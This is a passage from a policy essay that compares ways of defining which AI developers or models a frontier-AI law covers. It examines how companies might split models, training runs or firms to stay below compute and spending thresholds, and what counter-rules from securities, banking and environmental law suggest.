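From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised yearly summaries of these incidents. If it publishes only a total, readers will have the same difficulty as with the SEC's 755 actions. The office could avoid this by giving separate figures for causes, affected systems and follow-up reports, and by sorting incidents by the date they happened. It would also need a measure of how much companies used their agents. If a company's incidents rose from 19 to 25 while its agents did twice as much work, its rate of incidents per unit of work would have fallen by about a third.

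## Would regulating developers instead of models prevent splitting?

Entity-based regulation covers a company because of its size or activities, whatever models it makes. Its appeal is that it would matter much less whether a fine-tuned copy is a new model or whether discarded branches count towards a compute total. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose it for frontier AI companies. They count five to ten of these in the United States.

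### Why model-based triggers misfire

Ball and Ramakrishnan start with o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI that outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. They think it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill. Within months, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in the same subjects. They see no reason to assume that hundreds of such small models working together are less dangerous than one large model above the threshold.

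They also expected a fixed threshold to cover too many models, because the strongest models of the next few years would probably pass any threshold set in 2025, and many ordinary models would later pass it too. So far, failing to cover strong models seems to be the more pressing problem. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, some of the 2026 Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

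Regulators could refine how they count compute, but new methods keep raising questions. Suppose a covered model discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train a successor below the threshold. Should the law cover the successor, and does it matter if human researchers did half the work? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does its training ever end? Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could answer these questions. But states might answer them differently, companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold, and regulators would spend scarce staff time auditing compute records without making anyone safer.

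A law could instead cover any model that shows dangerous abilities. Developers would then have a reason not to look for them, although the public depends on developers to find out what their models can do. Such abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

Some risks don't belong to any single model. A company may fail to protect a secret training method or to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model trained on data about biological threats. Each model could pass its own assessment, but the two together could help somebody make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, which American law regulates largely as companies because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators approve drugs individually, by contrast,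 because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

They don't think rules based on use would work either, since a model's users can seldom detect a flaw that arose in training. Such rules can also apply very broadly. By their reading, a 2025 Texas bill might have required an employer that advertised a job on social media to write an impact assessment.

### A billion-dollar trigger

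Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A law could count only compute spending, or combine spending with a compute threshold. It could also use one large model to identify a company and then regulate all of that company's risky activities, which they consider a sensible intermediate step.

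They also leave the duties open, partly because they may disagree about them. The lightest version would require companies to disclose their riskiest activities, and the heaviest would resemble the constant inspection of nuclear plants. In between, a company might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or bring in independent auditors before especially risky decisions.

Disclosure is the example they develop furthest. A covered company would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or uses. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it calls the result a new model, an update or a product. This would work well in the earlier example, where a developer released five updates worth 3 points each. If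 all five came out between two regular reports, the second report would have to account for a gain of 15 points. Somebody would still have to judge which decisions are major, but a mistake would only delay disclosure until the next regular report.

A spending trigger also removes the reason to divide a training run. A company that spends $1.4 billion on AI research comes under the rules whether it trains one model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations or two with 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> each. The rules also cover models it never releases.

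In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a mixed version for federal law. It would cover developers of models that take more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, provided they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Every six months, they would publish a report on the risks from all the models they offer to customers, plus any substantially riskier ones they use internally. A new model would need its own system card only if it was materially more capable than the developer's earlier models, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one.

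These rules would cover Anthropic and its largest competitors. Anthropic had suggested a revenue cutoff of about $100 million in an earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. The newer cutoff is five times as high but counts only revenue from AI, so grocery sales would not bring a supermarket chain under the rules.

### Where a company ends

A company that spends $1.8 billion on AI could try to split the spending equally between two subsidiaries, each below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already deal with this problem. Courts can hold owners responsible for a company they use as a front, and labour law can treat closely integrated businesses as one employer. They add that it would be obvious if a company tried to evade the rule, because so few companies work at the frontier.

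This is a good answer for subsidiaries, although the sample wording covers "an individual or entity" and doesn't mention affiliates. A law that applied California's control test (as it appears in the Counsel Stack database's copy of the law) to spending would fill that gap. The two subsidiaries' spending would then be added together, for a total of $1.8 billion.

A control test works less well for companies that work together without one controlling the other. Suppose two companies each spend $600 million on AI and each own half of a joint venture that spends another $900 million. If neither partner controls the venture alone, an affiliate rule may leave all three below a $1 billion threshold. Counting half of the venture's spending toward each partner, as the equity share method does in carbon accounting, would bring each partner to $1.05 billion.

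Money that a developer pays a contractor to train its model is still money spent on developing it, but contributions from cloud partners are harder to classify. Suppose a cloud company gives a laboratory $700 million of computing time in return for a minority stake, and the laboratory spends another $500 million in cash. The laboratory's total spending is $1.2 billion if the computing time counts and $500 million if it doesn't. A minority stake doesn't necessarily give the cloud company control, so the two may not be affiliates.

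A spin-off can separate companies that still have the same owners. If a parent distributes its laboratory's shares to its own investors, and none of them holds a controlling stake, the parent and the laboratory stop being affiliates. The ownership filings required by the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would help a regulator notice this at a private developer, but a publicly traded developer has to list only owners of 50 percent or more.

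Selling a model creates the same difficulty as selling a power plant. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), made a buyer take on the developer's duties if it acquired full rights to a frontier model and the seller kept none. The amended law's definitions leave this rule out. Under the billion-dollar trigger, a buyer could pay $2 billion for a finished model and still fall outside the rules, because buying a model isn't clearly research or development.

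Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that these arrangements would be easy to see, but a regulator could know about a spin-off and still have no rule for counting the two companies together. The Atlantic Council describes a similar weakness in American policy on access to AI, which relies on companies to decide which customers are a security risk. OpenAI and Google reportedly supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. The subsidiaries were customers, not regulated developers, but the case shows why a rule about companies has to specify how far it extends to other companies linked by ownership.

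### Small firms and large firms

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised against generic company-level thresholds. They pointed out that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek did, and that even major developers may look small by measures such as the number of employees. A threshold based on overall size could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI.

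Their report, published a few weeks before the Carnegie paper, concerned the usual measures of size, not AI spending. A trigger of $1 billion in AI research spending answers most of the complaint about large firms. It would exclude the retailer in the earlier example, which spent $400 million on AI over three years. A company that spent $2 billion on general-purpose models and got poor results would still be covered, though periodic reports might be only a small burden.

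The complaint about small firms is much harder to answer. At the earlier price of about $139 million for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a company could buy 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for $973 million. It could train a model well above California's threshold and stay below the billion-dollar trigger if its other research costs were low enough. Efficiency is also improving sixfold a year, so an ability that costs $120 million to train now will cost about $3 million in two years.

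Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They suggest that a separate set of company rules might work if only a manageable number of firms could build such models. If the ability spread more widely, they would invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They still think the largest developers need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

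### The defence of model-based triggers

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), commenting on an early version of the California study in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to company-level thresholds. They accept that extra inference improves a model's answers. But they argue that for any fixed amount of inference, a model with more training tends to do better, so a developer that cuts training to avoid a rule gives up some ability. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls compute thresholds the best tool available for reducing the burden of regulation.

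How much capability a developer must give up to stay below a compute threshold depends on its other ways of gaining capability. Ansari cites a study by Pistillo and Villalobos that identifies four ways to reach frontier capabilities below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Arnold and Bernardo would therefore update the threshold regularly and combine it with capability tests. Bommasani and colleagues likewise say that training compute should not be the only test and works best as a first filter.

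The Center for Data Innovation also wants frontier laws to stay focused on models, but with a capability-based definition that changes over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers one such definition, covering general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Old models would automatically no longer be covered, while a small firm's leading model would be. Developers would have a weaker incentive not to look for dangers under this definition, because outsiders can run general tests on a released model, though not on one kept inside the company.

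### Four questions about each unit

| Unit | How cheaply can a company divide it? | How well does it track risk? | How early can a regulator observe it? | Who is wrongly included or missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Almost free, by stopping and resuming | Poorly, since one model may need several runs | Before it starts, if the developer reports its plans | Misses models trained in stages |
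| Model | Cheap for versions and students, expensive for the main pre-training | Fairly well for general ability, less well for specific dangers | Compute before training, capability only afterwards | Includes large harmless models, misses small capable ones |
| System, by use | Often cheap, by separating tasks or changing the stated purpose | Well for known uses, poorly for flaws from training | When somebody sells it or puts it to use | Includes trivial uses, misses unexpected ones |
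| Developer | Expensive if the owners must give up control, cheaper through partnerships | Well for security and internal practices, poorly for small firms | From budgets at the start of the year, from accounts at the end | Includes big spenders with weak models, misses small firms with strong ones |

The developer is usually the most expensive unit to divide. Suppose complying with the regulation costs a developer $20 million a year. Splitting into two independent companies might require a second computing cluster and a second research team, which would cost far more.

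Neither compute nor spending is easy to verify early. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, US and UK rely on figures that developers report themselves, and have no independent technical way to check them. Auditors examine large companies' accounts, but published accounts may not separate general-purpose AI research from other research. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law can fail when companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

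### One licensed model under every rule

Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and licenses it to a specialist firm with different owners. The specialist adds 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to turn it into an agent that finds security flaws in software. The finished model took 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total. The laboratory spent $1.5 billion on AI research last year. The specialist spent $200 million and earned $100 million.

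| What the rule covers | The laboratory | The specialist |
|---|---|---|
| A single training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No | No |
| Any model above 10<sup>26</sup> in total, whoever finishes it | No | Yes |
| California's frontier developers | No | Apparently not |
| The EU's general-purpose models | Yes | Probably not, since it added less than a third |
| Systems with a high-risk use | Not for the base model alone | Only if its product has a listed use |
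| Companies that spend over $1 billion on AI research | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's mixed test | Yes | No |

California's law leaves the same gap here as when two subsidiaries train one model in turn. The finished product is a frontier model, but neither company seems to count as a frontier developer. New York's wording on persons "acting in concert" might apply if the two companies had planned the whole project together, but treating every licence as joint action would stretch that wording.

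In California, the laboratory could avoid the law by leaving roughly the last fifth of the training to the specialist. Under the billion-dollar company-level trigger, it would gain nothing from this because the rules would cover it anyway. But nobody would have to assess the finished model, which may be more dangerous than the one the laboratory licensed out. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's disclosure duty, the laboratory might have to report the licence as a major decision, but it could test the specialist's version only if the licence allowed it to.

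*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register each frontier model with the government and confidentially disclose its training, tests and known risks. Commercial buyers would face penalties if they didn't check that a model was registered. If the finished model needed its own registration, the specialist's customers would have a reason to insist that it be registered, however small the specialist was. The government could also suspend a registration to stop sales of a dangerous model. But registration alone would not require the specialist to run any tests.

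The problem grows if the laboratory publishes the base model's weights instead of licensing them. Thousands of firms could then develop it further without telling the laboratory, and most would spend far less than $1 billion. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads such a model for internal use should have to check its registration. Suspending the registration could stop commercial services, but it wouldn't delete copies people already had.

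Someone could also distil the published model into a smaller one, called a student. The first version of New York's law counted a frontier model's student as a frontier model if the student's training compute cost more than $5 million. But a developer had duties only after spending more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a small firm whose only frontier model was a $6 million student would have had none.

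Arnold and Bernardo suggest that similar models could share paperwork, while rules meant to prevent particular dangers might also need to cover modified and distilled versions. In the licensing example, a law could require whoever finishes a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations to test it, and reserve company-wide duties for large developers. The specialist would then test its security agent, and the laboratory would report on the base model, the licence and its internal use of AI. The law would still have to define when a modified model needs new tests, but the laboratory's company-wide duties would no longer depend on that definition.

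## Which rules against splitting work, and what do they cost?

Even when a law covers whole developers, a developer can divide its spending between partners or spin off its laboratory to stay below the threshold. A regulator can respond by counting the units together, or by reducing the difference between a company's obligations just below the threshold and just above it. Lawmakers have tried both, but there is limited evidence on how much splitting either approach prevented.

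### Joining related share sales

An American company that sells shares has to register the sale with the SEC and publish a good deal about itself, unless an exemption applies. Under one exemption, Rule 506(b), a company that doesn't advertise the sale can sell to any number of accredited investors (mostly institutions and wealthy people) and to up to 35 others who understand investing. A company with 70 non-accredited buyers might therefore split the sale in two, with 35 of them in each. The SEC's integration doctrine, which dates from 1933, is meant to prevent this by treating the two sales as one. The combined sale is over the limit, so all of it loses the exemption.

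From 1962 the SEC used five factors to decide whether to treat two sales as one: whether they belonged to a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, happened at about the same time, brought in the same kind of payment, and served the same general purpose. Suppose a company sells shares in March to build a factory and more shares in July to repay a loan. The security and the payment match, the purpose doesn't, and the other two factors are arguable. Fenwick's *SEC Adopts Amendments Facilitating Opportunities for Access to Additional Capital* reports the usual complaint that the SEC never explained how much each factor weighed or how many a company had to meet. From 1982 a company could avoid the test by leaving six months between sales. Without that gap, the test often discouraged companies from combining different ways of raising money, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's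 *The SEC’s Evolving Integration Doctrine*.

In November 2020 the SEC replaced the five factors with Rule 152, which generally treats sales as separate if they are more than 30 days apart or if each meets the conditions of its own exemption. The Consumer Federation of America objected that the doctrine's original goal "is gone under this approach", because a company can divide one financing into several exempt sales as long as each qualifies. The SEC (2021) kept one safeguard, a clause that withdraws the rule's protection from any "plan or scheme to evade" registration, even if every sale technically complies. Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test* describes this clause as enigmatic, and companies can't be sure what would count as a scheme.

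Other commenters wanted the doctrine abolished. Rutheford Campbell told the SEC that it raised costs, did nothing to protect investors and hurt small companies most. Small companies can still lose an exemption by accident under the simpler rule. Jenkins (2025), in *Integration*, quotes a letter from two lawyers, Stan Keller and Richard Leisner, about a buyer who first heard of a company through an advertisement a year or more earlier. Unless the company got to know that buyer properly before the new sale began, it can lose the exemption for the whole sale because of that one purchase, since the rule sets no date after which the old advertisement stops counting. Leisner added that this mostly threatens companies too small to attract a professional broker. In January 2026, SEC staff were still revising older guidance to match the 2020 rule (freewritings.law, *More CDI Updates from the SEC Including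 More Clarity on Integration Rules*, 2026).

The SEC predicted that its amendments would have only a marginal effect on the number of registered sales, but no one has measured how either test affects splitting.

An AI version would list the links that make several models count as one, such as a shared base model, a joint budget or release as a single product. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a limited rule of this kind. As *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains, a covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations counted as a "derivative" of the original, not a separate covered model. The rule would have grouped small changes with a base model already above the threshold, but it would not have grouped several models below it.

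A link also has to be limited to one developer, or to developers working together. Suppose 50 unrelated firms download the same free model and each add 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If a shared base were enough to join them, their additions alone would total 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each firm would owe duties because of what the other 49 had done.

The links are hard to define precisely. When the EPA (2009) tried to define which industrial projects depend on each other, commenters from every side replied that its definitions and examples were too rigid and would join independent projects or separate dependent ones. Until then, companies had relied on agency letters about particular plants, often written after a dispute had begun, which didn't transfer well to other plants. The agency admitted that its eventual test also left grey areas, but the test covered only future projects,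 which spared owners an unfair surprise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that companies facing an unclear definition may do more than the law requires, or break it by accident, and that everyone, including the public, then pays for the litigation.

### Counting over a period

After the SEC cut the safe gap between sales to 30 days, a company could have sold shares to 35 non-accredited investors about once a month, or about 400 a year. The SEC therefore capped the number at 35 in any 90 days across all of a company's Rule 506(b) sales, which brings the yearly figure down to about 140. O'Melveny's *Overview of New Securities Act Rule 152 on Integration* (2021) explains that the cap is meant to prevent serial sales. Other exemptions limit the money raised instead. For example, a company can raise up to $5 million from crowdfunding in 12 months, however many campaigns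 it runs.

A big advantage of a running total is that nobody has to decide whether two sales are related. But the regulator still has to specify what to add up and over how long.

American banks have had to report large cash transactions since 1972, when the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. People split deposits to avoid the reports, so in 1987 the Treasury told banks to combine each person's transactions within one business day. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) shows that even this short window causes trouble. A bank has to combine cash from different branches and machines, and count it toward both the person who hands it over and the person it belongs to. Some of the banks that GAO interviewed recorded everyone who brought in cash, one did so only from $500, and three large ones did not ask who brought in amounts below $10,000. One bank described reports that named more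 than 750 parties. Investigators complained that big merged reports could mix the transactions of unrelated people and make the money harder to follow.

Law enforcement agencies used the main federal database to open only about 5.4 percent of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023. This is partly because the threshold is old. Adjusting it for inflation, from $10,000 in 1972 to about $72,880 in 2023, would have removed at least 90 percent of the reports each year since 2014. Lawmakers from both parties were still asking for a higher threshold in July (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

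An AI law could add up all the compute that a developer uses to train general-purpose models in any twelve-month period. Short periods are easy to get around by waiting, as when a bank customer avoids a one-day window by depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. An AI developer would have to wait much longer to get around a three-year window, but that window would also combine the compute of unrelated models.

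### Punishing the purpose

In 1986, Congress passed the statute now in the U.S. Code as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, which makes it a crime to arrange cash transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 on each of two consecutive days because that was each day's takings has not broken this law, but dividing $18,000 into the same two deposits to avoid the report is an offence called structuring, even if the money was earned legally.

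In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors also had to prove the defendant knew that structuring was illegal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, agents usually hadn't collected evidence of this, so prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and people already convicted asked courts to reopen theirs. In September 1994, Congress removed the requirement, and prosecutors have since had to prove only that the defendant meant to avoid the report.

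The easier standard still left plenty of room for abuse. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had seized money under the law. In 91 percent of 278 sampled investigations where the auditors could trace the money, the owners had obtained it legally. These owners included jewellers, restaurants and scrap dealers. Agents mostly relied on the pattern of deposits and questioned the owners after seizing the money. In 54 cases the owners gave a reasonable explanation, and in most of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked it. Similar cases also had different outcomes. The Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", which were faster than investigating drug traffickers. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing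 legally obtained money except in exceptional circumstances, and it later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

These figures show whom the IRS pursued. How much structuring the offence deters is unmeasured.

A rule against splitting in AI might forbid a developer to divide a model, a training run or a company "for the purpose of keeping any part below a threshold". There are so few frontier developers that an investigator could read budgets and internal messages in each case instead of guessing the purpose from totals. But companies would learn to keep their reasons out of writing, and an honest developer just below the threshold might have to prove an ordinary reason for stopping there.

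AI law could also borrow from cash rules the requirement that banks report transactions that look structured to avoid the reporting threshold, so that the government doesn't rely on depositors to report themselves. In March 2026 the Treasury's FinCEN lowered the cash-reporting threshold to $1,000 for certain money-service businesses near the border, and encouraged them to report customers who seemed to be evading the new threshold. A cloud company could likewise report a customer whose training runs looked like pieces of one model, though this would not help with a developer that trains in its own data centres.

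### Keeping a status once acquired

Another type of rule makes a status permanent, so that an owner gains nothing by dropping below the threshold later. Under US rules on toxic air pollutants, a plant is "major" if it could emit at least 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several combined. Under the "once in, always in" policy that the EPA adopted in 1995, a plant that was major on the first date it had to comply with a standard had to keep following the standards for major plants, even if it later reduced its potential emissions.

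Suppose a plant could emit 30 tons of a solvent, and the required controls cut this to 3. Without the policy, its owner can accept a limit of 9.9 tons, leave the major category and let emissions more than triple, if no other rule prevents it. The policy keeps emissions at 3 tons. But it also keeps the strict rules in place for an owner who replaces the solvent with something harmless, which removes one incentive to make that change.

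Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification* traces how the policy of permanent status changed. The EPA dropped the policy in 2018 because the Clean Air Act sets no time limit on leaving the category, and made that view a rule in 2020. In September 2024 it restored part of the policy for certain plants covered by standards on seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Congress and the president cancelled the 2024 rule in June 2025, and the EPA removed its wording on 2 January 2026. The article gives no emissions figures, so it can't show whether plants that left the category mostly cleaned up or mostly relaxed their controls.

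Permanent status also makes crossing the threshold for the first time much more burdensome, which gives developers a stronger reason to stay below it from the start. An AI law could reduce this effect by having the status expire, say, three years after a developer's most recent covered model. During that time, the duties would also have to cover the developer's smaller models, which they don't under California's law.

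### Making the line matter less

Duties that rise gradually reduce the reward for splitting, without anyone having to detect it. Let D(x) be the cost of the duties on a unit of size x. Dividing the unit into n equal parts pays when

D(x) − nD(x/n) > (n − 1)s

where s is again the cost of creating each extra unit. Take the activity of size 60 from the first splitting example, with s = 2, where dividing it into three paid. If the duties rise in proportion to size instead of starting all at once, at one-twelfth of a unit of cost for each unit of size, the whole activity owes 5 and so do the three parts together. The owner would spend 4 for nothing.

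Some of the reward for splitting returns when duties rise faster than size. If the duties on an activity of size x were x²/720, the undivided activity would still owe 5, but two units of 30 would owe only 2.5 between them. Splitting would save 2.5 at a cost of 2.

Securities law increases disclosure requirements in steps. The SEC's *Facilitating Capital Formation and Expanding Investment Opportunities by Improving Access to Capital* (2021) explains that a company selling to non-accredited investors under Rule 506(b) must give them more financial information if the sale exceeds $20 million. The higher level of disclosure includes audited accounts. A company that wants $21 million still has a reason to stop at $20 million, but it avoids only the additional disclosure. The drawback is that smaller sellers must disclose financial information too, and the effect of this design on splitting is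 also unmeasured.

Separate triggers for cost and compute help only if meeting either one is enough to bring a model under the law. In May 2024, SB 1047 covered a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *or* one that should perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test and required more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations *and* a cost above $100 million, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying under either threshold. Casper and colleagues, who want independent triggers, add that cost is a useful check when a developer buys answers from somebody else's model, because the developer has an invoice for the answers even if it may not know how much compute went into them.

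If their itemised accounts covered all of a developer's training, work missing from one model's account should appear in another's, so the regulator would be more likely to find the parts and recombine them. In the first splitting example, a one in seven chance of this was enough to make the owner comply. Nobody knows how much audited compute accounts would raise the chance. The unread cash reports also show the risk of collecting accounts that no one has time to check.

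A law can also let a regulator designate a unit that falls below the threshold. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from its scientific panel. The Commission assesses whether a model's abilities or impact match those of the models the strict rules are meant for, using seven criteria that include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. Because the criteria apply to one model at a time, they are better suited to identifying a small but unusually strong model than several modest models that are dangerous together.

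Designation also works only if the regulator is willing to use it. Texas had the power to treat ITC's tanks as one project, and its own staff raised the problem, but the terminal still avoided the major review. But if a regulator uses the power freely, a small developer can't predict when it will have to comply.

| Counter-rule | Easiest way round it | Who pays when it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Joining related units | Remove the link that the test looks for | Separate projects that share a link |
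| Total over a period | Wait until older activity drops out | Companies with several unrelated projects |
| Offence based on purpose | Keep an ordinary reason on file | Honest owners with an unlucky pattern |
| Lasting status | Never cross the line | Owners who really clean up |
| Graduated duties | Stop at the edge of a step | Small units that used to owe nothing |
| Separate triggers | Stay below both | Developers of expensive but weak models |
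| Itemised accounts | Move work into an item that doesn't count | Every company, in paperwork |
| Designation | Keep the model out of sight | Developers who can't predict the decision |

The most direct evidence that a rule limited splitting comes from Massenz's Dutch study. The rule, which is not in this table, was a capital requirement for new companies. It raised s for everybody, including people starting an ordinary business. The equivalent for AI would be a fee for each model, which would be hard on small developers and trivial for large ones.

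### Three models at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in January. It then trains three versions of that model, each with another 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations: one for programming in March, one for science in July and one for office work in November. It trains nothing else. Each finished model takes 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. Counting the base once, the developer uses 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in total.

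| Rule | What the regulator looks at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No aggregation | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for each model | No duties |
| Shared-base test | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the three together | Covered from November |
| Twelve-month total | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> from January to December | Covered from November |
| Purpose test | Why the developer chose three models | Depends on its records |
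| Graduated duties | 0.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> for each model | Some duties for all three |

Under the shared-base test, the total passes the line a third of the way through the November training, when two of the models are already on sale. A fair rule would give the developer time to test those two instead of treating their release as a violation. It would also count the base only once. If the base had taken 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and each version another 1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the true total would be 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, but adding up the operations for each of the three finished models would give 1.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

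The developer could escape this test by training three separate base models. That would take another 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would cost about $83 million at the price assumed earlier, so few developers would do it to save $20 million in compliance costs. Starting from another company's free model would be much cheaper, if a good enough one existed.

The twelve-month total gives the same answer as the shared-base test but is far easier to avoid. If the developer delays the third model until February, the January base falls outside the window, and no twelve-month period contains more than 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The total would also cover a company that trained two unrelated models at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> each.

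Under the purpose test, two developers with identical models can get different results. One planned a single model of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but built three smaller ones at its lawyers' suggestion and now sells them through one chat window. The other built three because it had three groups of customers who wanted different things. A regulator could tell the two apart only from their original plans, which the first developer has a strong incentive not to keep.

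For the graduated version, suppose registration starts at 10<sup>25</sup> operations and costs 1 unit per model, safety tests start at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and cost 4 more, and an outside audit starts at 10<sup>26</sup> and costs another 5. A developer would owe 10 for a single model of 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 15 for the three models, so dividing the work no longer saves anything. If all the duties had started at 10<sup>26</sup>, it would have owed nothing for the three. The drawback is that a small developer whose only model took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations now pays 5 instead of nothing. The larger developer could also still game the steps by stopping each model at 4.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would reduce the total to 3, if it was willing to give up almost a fifth of the training.
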